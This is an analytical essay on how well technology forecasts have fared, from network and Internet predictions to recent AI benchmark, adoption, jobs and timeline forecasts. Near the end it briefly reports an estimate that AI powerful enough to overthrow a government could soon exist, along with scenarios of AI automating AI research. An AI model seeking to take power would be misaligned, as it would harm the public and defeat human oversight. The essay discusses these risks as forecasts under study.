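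The same engineer scored other people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none got more than about 10 percent of their predictions right. People who knew one industry from the inside, such as early leaders of Microsoft, did much better. But the engineer chose these insiders from memory, and people remember the insiders who were right. Still, the contrast agrees with Pool's finding about the telephone, since insiders usually know both the product and its customers.

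Reviewers can also agree on the score and disagree about what it means. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both accept that about 45 percent of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast arrived. Muehlhauser compared that rate with the confidence Kahn and Wiener had expressed and called them hugely overconfident. Karnofsky thought 40 to 50 percent was a respectable rate for interesting predictions and treated overconfidence as a separate fault. Both are right, and which point matters more depends on the reader. A list that is half right is useful for ideas about what might happen, but someone who has to build a factory for one item on it needs to know the odds.

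Karnofsky had a reason to hope for a good result. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can forecast that far ahead. He admitted that there was no clear benchmark for "fine". Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". It is difficult to say more without a measure of how hard the predictions were.

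### The missing score for social consequences

Years before most of these studies, Muehlhauser read many old predictions and reported in *Futurism's Track Record* the impression that futurists were fairly good at saying what would be technically possible, too optimistic about dates, and hardly able to predict long-term social consequences. Muehlhauser said that testing this impression would take a systematic survey, but the later studies mostly didn't test it.

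Albright's hundred items were technical innovations, so none of his nine fields covers effects on politics or relationships. Mullins used six subjects: technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources. The economic forecasts did worst, with 18 percent right compared with 37 percent for technology, but most of them were about growth and output, not what a technology would change. Pool's four types do separate use from social change. Elon's students applied them to 244 statements about the Internet, but nobody then graded the results.

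There is no reliable hit rate for claims like "networks will make people lonelier" or "networks will strengthen democracy". Nobody has measured whether forecasters who are right about a technology's capabilities are better than others at predicting its effects, or whether they more often misjudge the direction of a social change or its size. Scoring forecasts also misses the effects that no forecaster mentioned.

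One reason for the gap is that social claims take much more work to score. To check the forecast about satellite broadcasts, Albright's judges only had to know whether people could buy a dish. To check the forecast about tolerance, a scorer has to choose a measure, find data from before and after, and work out how much of any change the Internet caused. The economists who paid thousands of people to leave Facebook needed a large experiment to answer an even narrower question.

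Forecasts about society can be scored if the questions are precise from the start. From the late 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics for probabilities on questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. A random guess on that question would be right a third of the time, which provides a baseline for scoring. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts that looked as much as 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to borders. None of the questions was about the effects of a new technology.

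## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

Tetlock's specialists gave probabilities on precisely worded questions about borders and nuclear weapons. People who forecast AI have recently become similarly precise. Many give a number and a date, and some give a probability, which network forecasters almost never did. AI forecasts are therefore easier to score, although most of the record covers only the past two years.

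### Test scores and a famous mathematics problem

Developers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. FrontierMath, one of the hardest, consists of mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined a forecasting panel and estimated that the best model would solve 32 percent of the problems by the end of 2026. Most of the panel gave lower estimates. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

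Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

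The table gives some of the forecasts Todd checked. The length of a software task is the time a human expert would need to complete it, as estimated by the evaluation group METR. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath problems solved, end of 2026 | 32 percent (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23 percent (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
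| Longest software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd attributes part of the error to treating exponential growth as linear. Suppose a score starts at 2 percent and doubles every six months. A forecaster who sees it rise from 2 to 4 and expects another two points every six months will predict 10 percent two years after the start, but the score will be 32 percent. Todd also couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

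One group of forecasters came close on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks forecasts from a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They were too high on a programming benchmark (they forecast 88 percent and the result was 81) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62 percent and 82). So Todd's "almost everyone" doesn't include a group that already expected rapid progress.

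The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Eric Schmidt, who had warned about viruses in 1995, was one of the few people to predict such a result. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

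*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts on Todd's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. This happened within about a year. That doesn't make the forecast a mistake, but if the experts thought each year equally likely, they were giving it about a 6 percent chance per year. Todd's own estimate was 7 percent by the end of 2027.

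These misses are weaker evidence than so many misses would normally be, because the forecasts all depended on the same trend. Once AI began to improve faster than people assumed, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue were likely to fail together.

One of the boldest forecasts also did well. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. The group estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At 80 percent, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after two and a half. The scenario described the path the group thought most likely, and its median dates were later.

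AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression, with one hit among five settled forecasts. The hit was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions and uses AI models to verify its verdicts, whereas Todd mostly scored the middle estimates of groups, which are rarely extreme. The attention-grabbing predictions generally expected progress too early, while the groups expected it too late.

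### A billion users and six percent of working hours

OpenAI intended ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026). On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced more than a billion active users across its products, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Under the strict rule, OpenAI missed its target by seven months, though a company's target is only partly a forecast. By early December, ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying (DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

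Comparisons of adoption speed depend on the start date chosen. ChatGPT reached a billion users faster than Facebook did, but sources differ on how long Facebook took. BNN Bloomberg gives six years, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004, opened to the general public in September 2006 and reached a billion users in October 2012, so the six-year figure probably starts in 2006.

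Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than most forecasters expected. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI scored expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but the companies had $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* forecast $38 billion in revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

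The videotex forecasts were far too high, but they were made before videotex was widely used. All these AI forecasts were made after ChatGPT had become popular, so nobody had to estimate the chance that it would fail.

The share of adults aged 18 to 64 in the United States who used generative AI rose from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, also by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the Internet had, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. The blog of the security company IEMLabs quotes adoption rates three years after launch of 54.6 percent for generative AI, 30.1 percent for the Internet and 19.7 percent for the personal computer.

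That comparison flatters AI. A household that wanted the Internet in 1996 usually had to buy a computer and a modem and pay for a subscription. Someone who wanted to try ChatGPT needed only a phone or computer that was already online, and paid nothing. Most of AI's lead also dates from its first two years. Between August 2000 and September 2001, the share of American homes with Internet access rose by about 8 points a year from a starting level of 41.5 percent. Use of generative AI has risen by about 10 points a year from a similar level. (One figure counts homes and the other counts people, so the comparison is rough.)

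Many people who use AI also use it lightly. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but AI assisted only 6.3 percent of working hours. Most forecasters on Todd's panel had expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7 percent. Todd forecast 12 percent by 2027 and thinks this may still be on track. If the two sources measure the same thing, the share rose by only 0.6 points in the first half of 2026 and would have to grow about three times as fast to reach 12 percent by the end of 2027.

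Estimates for companies vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* gives about 30 percent for firms with more than 250 employees. It also gives 88 percent from a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms, which counted any firm using AI in at least one business function. A forecast that most firms would use AI by 2025 would be right or wrong depending on the survey.

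### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and both deadlines have now passed.

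The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about reading scans from his advice about training. The prediction was about what AI could do, which was within Hinton's expertise, and it was partly right. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that found pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most radiology models are built to detect one condition in one kind of image, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models, which together covered only a small part of what radiologists read.

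Hinton's advice wrongly implied that hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists. One business professor told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10 percent in ten years. AI Forecast Ledger quotes a count that rose 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. A residency takes five or six years, so a medical student who began one in 2017 despite Hinton's advice would have finished around 2022, during a shortage.

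Three things kept demand up:

- Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Many malpractice insurers also refuse to cover software that works alone.
- Radiologists have other work. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images.
- Doctors order more scans when scans become faster and cheaper. Caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

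If AI halved the time spent on reading, it would free 18 percent of a radiologist's day, enough to handle about 22 percent more work (1 ÷ 0.82). Growth in caseloads alone would have used up that extra capacity. But the 2012 study counted meals and teaching in the working day, so a doctor who does little but read scans would save a larger share of the day.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI. That interpretation makes his claim about AI's capability defensible, but not his advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if reading scans was most of their job.

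Gans argues that radiology's survival suggests other jobs are safer than people feared, because radiology looked like the job most at risk. But few jobs have comparable protection from insurers and payment rules. Works in Progress contrasts radiology with content moderation at Facebook, where machines make 94 percent of decisions about removing posts.

### Was "47 percent of jobs" a forecast?

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerization. Newspapers often reported this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years.

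Frey and Osborne, with the help of machine-learning researchers, judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgments from nine traits in government job descriptions, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. The 47 percent is the share of workers in occupations that the model rated more than 70 percent likely to be automatable.

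The probability refers to whether a job could be automated, so it is a claim about capability. Frey and Osborne wrote that this might happen over "perhaps a decade or two", and said that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Their estimate is therefore only loosely dated, and it makes no claim about employment that could be checked. Newspapers reported it as a claim about social consequences, with a deadline of 2033. That claim has fared badly so far, since American employers had about 20 million more jobs in 2023 than in 2013.

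The ranking of occupations has a mixed record. It gave telemarketers a 99 percent risk of automation, and their number has since fallen by more than half. But the number of accountants and auditors has grown, despite a 94 percent risk. In 2016, economists working for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They looked at individual workers' tasks and found that most people in "high risk" occupations also did things that were hard to automate.

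Later researchers scored occupations by "exposure", the share of their tasks that AI could help with. Many people treat these scores as forecasts of who will use AI, which surveys can now check. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick et al., St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that some exposure scores explain about half of the variation in use between occupations. The scores overestimated use where errors or privacy matter. They predicted that 61 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but 16.8 percent did. About half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used it, roughly twice the predicted share.

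The scores are a poor guide to whether a particular worker uses AI, because in most occupations some workers do and others don't. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning matters. The forecasters asked what the technology could do for a job, much as the office planners of the 1970s did, but not whether the person doing the job would choose to use it.

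### Call centers and output per hour

Call centers look easier to automate than hospitals, since the work is mostly talk and few laws require a human to do it. In April 2024 K. Krithivasan, head of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, told the *Financial Times* that AI could leave very little need for call centers, perhaps in a year or so. A year later the Philippine outsourcing industry, much of it call centers, still employed about 1.8 million people, so his forecast was wrong under the strict rule.

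In an early study of a single AI tool, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gave them an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved roughly 15 percent more problems per hour, and new agents gained far more than experienced ones. If every call center gained 15 percent and the number of calls stayed the same, they would need about 13 percent fewer agents (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15). Chatbots that handle whole conversations could remove more jobs.

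There are signs of job losses among beginners. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Some economists blame the decline on higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 5 percent fewer customer service representatives in 2034 than in 2024, a forecast that is dated and far less dramatic than Krithivasan's.

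AI's effect on jobs is still hard to see across whole industries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link between an industry's use of AI and changes in its employment, in Europe or the United States. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but possibly for other reasons. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects* reports that most firms surveyed in the bank's district expected AI to cause little or no change in staffing over the next year. In March 2025, Todd expected most of the economy to carry on "pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed. They were right, though a forecast of little change over 18 months isn't very surprising.

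Economists' forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity differ widely. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the ten years after companies widely adopted it. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent in total over ten years, measuring output relative to labor and capital combined.

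Workers' reports of the time they save imply a gain between Goldman's forecast and Acemoglu's. FRED Blog gives savings of 1.6 percent of working hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If workers turned all the saved time into output, the increase between those dates would add about 0.35 percentage points a year to output per hour, a quarter of Goldman's figure. Labor makes up about 60 percent of costs, so the 2.2 percent would be worth about 1.3 percent by Acemoglu's measure, nearly twice his ten-year total. But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and some of the saved time may go on longer breaks. Even a small overestimate of the savings would be enough to bring the true figure down to Acemoglu's.

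In the survey that Epoch AI scored, forecasters also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did. Some had expected lost jobs and safety fears to alarm the public. The same forecasters had been nearly exact about FrontierMath, so at least on this one question, their accuracy about the technology didn't carry over to the public's reaction.

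### What forecasters now expect for society

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a leading researcher, runs the panel that Todd joined. It regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026.

One question used a ten-level scale of technological importance, on which credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 8 by 2040, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10. Over nine months, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The question is better than the *Economist* journalist's ranking of the Internet against the telephone and the printing press because it has a date and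 probabilities, though somebody will still have to decide in 2040 whether AI matters as much as electricity.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree, the median forecast was 2050. That date alone overstates the experts' confidence, because the two forecasts together imply only a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by the late 2050s. The experts answered before the summer's results in mathematics.

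Such questions can mislead even their organizers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would judge, in 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It first reported the answers as the chance of each outcome, then revised the report after critics objected, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* describe. The two can differ a lot. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 20 percent for rapid progress while considering it impossible.

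On the panel, 68 percent of experts, 67 percent of the public and 51 percent of superforecasters expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. About 73 percent of experts expected it to make people better at solving problems, but only 49 percent of the public did.

Elon University's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), a survey of about 300 technology experts, found a similar split. Its respondents expected AI to do more harm than good to empathy, deep thinking, mental well-being and six other human traits by 2035. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The respondents were volunteers, as in Elon's earlier surveys, so the results don't represent experts in general.

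| Forecast | Earliest check | What a scorer could use |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030 (median expert) | When a model passes | METR's measurements |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 2025) | 2030 | Job counts, though "could" protects the forecast |
| Productivity gain of no more than about 0.7 percent in ten years (Acemoglu) | 2034 | Productivity data, plus a way to isolate AI's share |
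| Customer service jobs fall 5 percent | 2035 | Government job counts |
| Harm to empathy and deep thinking (Elon University) | 2035 | Nothing agreed in advance |
| AI reaches level 8 or higher (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2040 | A vote among judges |
| People become worse at forming relationships (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2046 | Nothing agreed in advance |

AI will probably be able to complete eight-hour software tasks earlier than forecast. Superforecasters expected this in 2028, and the public expected it in 2037. In May 2026, METR measured the length of software tasks AI can complete at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that length doubles every seven months, its average rate since 2019, it will pass eight hours in early 2027, and it has recently grown faster than that.

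Organizers could make the two forecasts about people scoreable now. They could choose an existing survey that asks Americans how many close friends they have, record the current answer, and ask the panel to forecast the answer for 2030 and 2035. The panel would also have to forecast the answer for people who rarely use AI, since friendships may decline for other reasons.

AI may soon supply some of the forecasts. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, which would give scorers the large samples needed to measure calibration. But they have shown their skill on questions that could be settled soon afterwards, and a forecast about 2040 can't be checked until then, whether a person or an AI makes it.

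## Whether the record of network forecasts applies to AI

Someone who knows how network forecasts turned out might treat AI forecasts the same way, by believing the engineers about the machine and doubting them about society. The argument has four steps:

1. Network forecasters did better on what the technology could do and what people would use it for than on dates and social consequences.
2. They went wrong because people and institutions decided how fast networks spread and what they changed.
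3. AI's effects depend on the same people and institutions.
4. So today's claims about AI's social effects deserve less trust than claims about its abilities.

### Did forecasters know the machine better?

There is strong evidence that network forecasters got dates wrong. Videotex forecasters expected at least four times as many subscribers by 1990 as there were, and Hiltz and Turoff expected computer communication to match the telephone about 25 years before it did.

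The evidence on social consequences is more limited. The best comparison comes from scored predictions by three science fiction writers, which were more accurate about technology alone than about its economic or cultural effects. Many social claims were never scored, including five of the fourteen predictions that Hiltz and Turoff made in 1978.

Technical forecasts did not always hold up better than social ones. Metcalfe, a leading engineer, made a technical forecast that the Internet would collapse, and he was wrong. The 1982 warning about a stream of information leaving the home was a social forecast, and it came true, but few people had to decide anything for that to happen. A forecast's accuracy probably depends more on how many independent choices it requires than on whether it is technical or social.

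One AI forecast that can now be checked is "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He correctly predicted training runs costing over $100 million, AI programs that check one another's work, and AI assistants in 2026. He also predicted American limits on chip sales to China, but two years later than they came, and he expected new chip factories to open much sooner than they did.

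His political forecast failed. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, with American liberals and conservatives using separate sets of technology by 2026. He told Collier that in 2021 technology companies seemed to be moderating in favour of the left, and he had assumed this would continue. Instead, such moderation became unfashionable, and some companies changed sides.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cite Kokotajlo's essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, as evidence that capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. The essay supports them only partly, because its forecasts did well on the economy and badly on politics. Kokotajlo forecast that AI wouldn't have raised economic growth by 2026 and that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots, and he thinks he slightly underestimated adoption. He isn't sure that AI propaganda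 had little effect, because the people who could measure it don't publish. This is also a single essay, which people reread because so much of it came true.

### Stubborn people or expensive machines?

Many forecasts about networked computing were wrong because institutions limited what the technology changed. American election law kept the two-party system in place, and managers kept staff in the office for years after most homes could get broadband. Rob Kling complained that writers inferred a whole society from what computers could do, and his complaint fits these cases well.

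But forecasters also misjudged the technology itself. McCarthy didn't foresee the personal computer, and McKinsey's consultants misjudged what a mobile phone would become. Families who refused to pay $600 for a Viewtron terminal in 1983 looked uninterested in getting information at home, but many of them later carried phones that were far better terminals. They had held back partly because of price and quality, which engineers could improve.

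Better technology removes some obstacles that look social but not others. Home working was cheap and practical by 2005 but spread slowly until governments closed offices. A forecaster has to work out which kind of obstacle is in the way, and the record of network forecasts doesn't show how to do that in advance.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

The best-known case that AI will depend on the same people and institutions is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to be large but to take decades. They call AI "normal" because they expect people and organizations to control it and decide what to do with it, as with earlier technologies.

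"AI as Normal Technology" divides the spread of a technology into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws change to make full use of them. Each stage limits how fast the technology can spread, so faster invention doesn't remove the later delays. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the delay is widely known to be expensive.

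Their newsletter adds that "deployment is not diffusion", a distinction Palen and Grudin also drew for groupware. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day. The American Medical Association found that 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

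By November 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They criticize people who stop there instead of asking whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe. A forecast of slow effects therefore depends on the unstated assumption that nobody will fix the bottleneck.

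Narayanan and Kapoor's position in "AI as Normal Technology" is hard to score because they describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They also concede that many readers find the core of their thesis almost tautological, and they call it as much a prescription as a prediction. They did give a forecast with a date when the AI Futures Project's staff asked them what 2027 would look like, answering that it would be much like 2025.

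They also predicted more firmly that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections. By July 2026 AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on one benchmark, so that prediction may prove wrong. In September 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that automates AI research. Fourteen months later, measuring progress towards it was the first item on their research agenda.

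### Forecasts that were too slow

Network forecasters usually expected too much too soon. Recent AI forecasters have instead underestimated progress, as Todd did on FrontierMath. Dividing their bold forecasts by seven, based on how videotex forecasts turned out, would have made them even less accurate.

This weakens the last step of the argument, because claims about AI's abilities have also been wrong by large margins. But the same groups of forecasters were fairly close on AI's share of work tasks and right that the economy would carry on much as before. This leaves a narrower conclusion, that forecasts of AI eventually gaining a specific ability have usually been right, but forecasts of when have been unreliable and can be too early or too late.

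### Can AI do the work of deploying itself?

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users. The pair's evidence included a tool that hospitals bought to predict sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases. A hospital needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training to adopt such a tool, but a doctor needs only a phone to ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan. A study the group cites found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That is so far from the other figure for doctors, 12 percent, that the surveys must have counted different things. The group's explanation is that AI is general enough, and enough like a human assistant, to fit into the way people already work.

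The network record partly supports this, since much AI use, like email and unlike the meeting scheduler, doesn't need the whole office to join in. But email and personal computers spread through offices for years before productivity growth picked up, so quick adoption by individuals doesn't guarantee quick effects on the economy. Generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of American working hours in 2024, so the 6.3 percent in mid-2026 is fast growth from a low base.

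The group also expects advanced AI to help people overcome bureaucratic delays. It could draft applications, write the software that connects old systems, and train staff. These tasks take up much of the time that organizations need to adapt, so Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades may be too long even if they are right about the stages. But faster work would not remove every obstacle. An AI system could prepare a hospital's paperwork in minutes, but Medicare would still pay only for scans that a physician had read until someone with the authority changed the rule.

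### Can AI speed up AI research?

The comparison with networks is weakest for AI laboratories. Little regulation limits an AI company's own use of a new model, and its staff are already expert users. Similarly, ARPANET researchers relied on email decades before most households had it. If AI makes AI research much faster, capabilities could improve greatly before slower institutions act.

People disagree about how far this can go, partly because AI does best where a computer can check the answer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks enough of AI research can be checked this way. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he notes that researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. A critic he quotes objects that choosing a measure that can't be gamed is most of the work. Kapoor and colleagues see a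 widening gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers leading AI agents produced in their tests. Both sides could be right, since AI might speed up the measurable part of the work and leave the choice of direction to people.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its AI forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly AI that a company would rather have on its own than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

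Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. They infer that AI alone is multiplying the pace by about 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario, *AI 2027*.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two differ mainly over whether better AI could keep producing still better AI with a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks this would probably bring large gains quickly, and Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak.

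The outcome won't settle which of them reasons better. Suppose an observer trusts both equally at first and counts Kokotajlo's figure as 50 percent. If no such AI arrives before 2029, which is 80 percent likely on Erdil's view and 50 percent likely on Kokotajlo's, the observer's confidence in Erdil should rise to about 62 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.3). If it does arrive, confidence in Kokotajlo should rise to about 71 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.7). Both men agreed that their difference is not huge and that the world needs a plan in either case.

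### Which history to compare with

Networks are only one possible comparison, and the conclusion tends to depend on which comparison is chosen. Electricity suggests that factories will take decades to reorganize around AI. The history of AI itself once suggested deep scepticism, since Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrongly predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Nuclear weapons suggest that AI could have a rapid impact, since the United States built and used them within four years of deciding to try, without needing households to adopt them.

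The AI Futures Project prefers to compare AI to the early weeks of COVID-19. In March 2020 some people extrapolated from the curve of infections in Wuhan and correctly expected a pandemic, while others doubted it because most alarms prove false. But the group chose that example knowing how it ended, and it concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded.

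Whether the record of network forecasts applies to a forecast about AI probably depends on who has to act before the predicted effect occurs. Millions of employers must reorganize before AI transforms office work, so the record is a good guide there. It is a poor guide to whether laboratories will automate their own research, because only a few of them need to decide to do it.

### Are warnings of catastrophe the same kind of claim?

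Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Taken literally, this is a claim about what AI could be capable of, not about whether it would try to take power or whether somebody would use it to do so.

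Warnings of disaster don't depend on mass adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational change. They therefore base their case about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, rather than on slow adoption. So the slow spread of videotex is not a reason to dismiss a warning about AI-assisted attacks.

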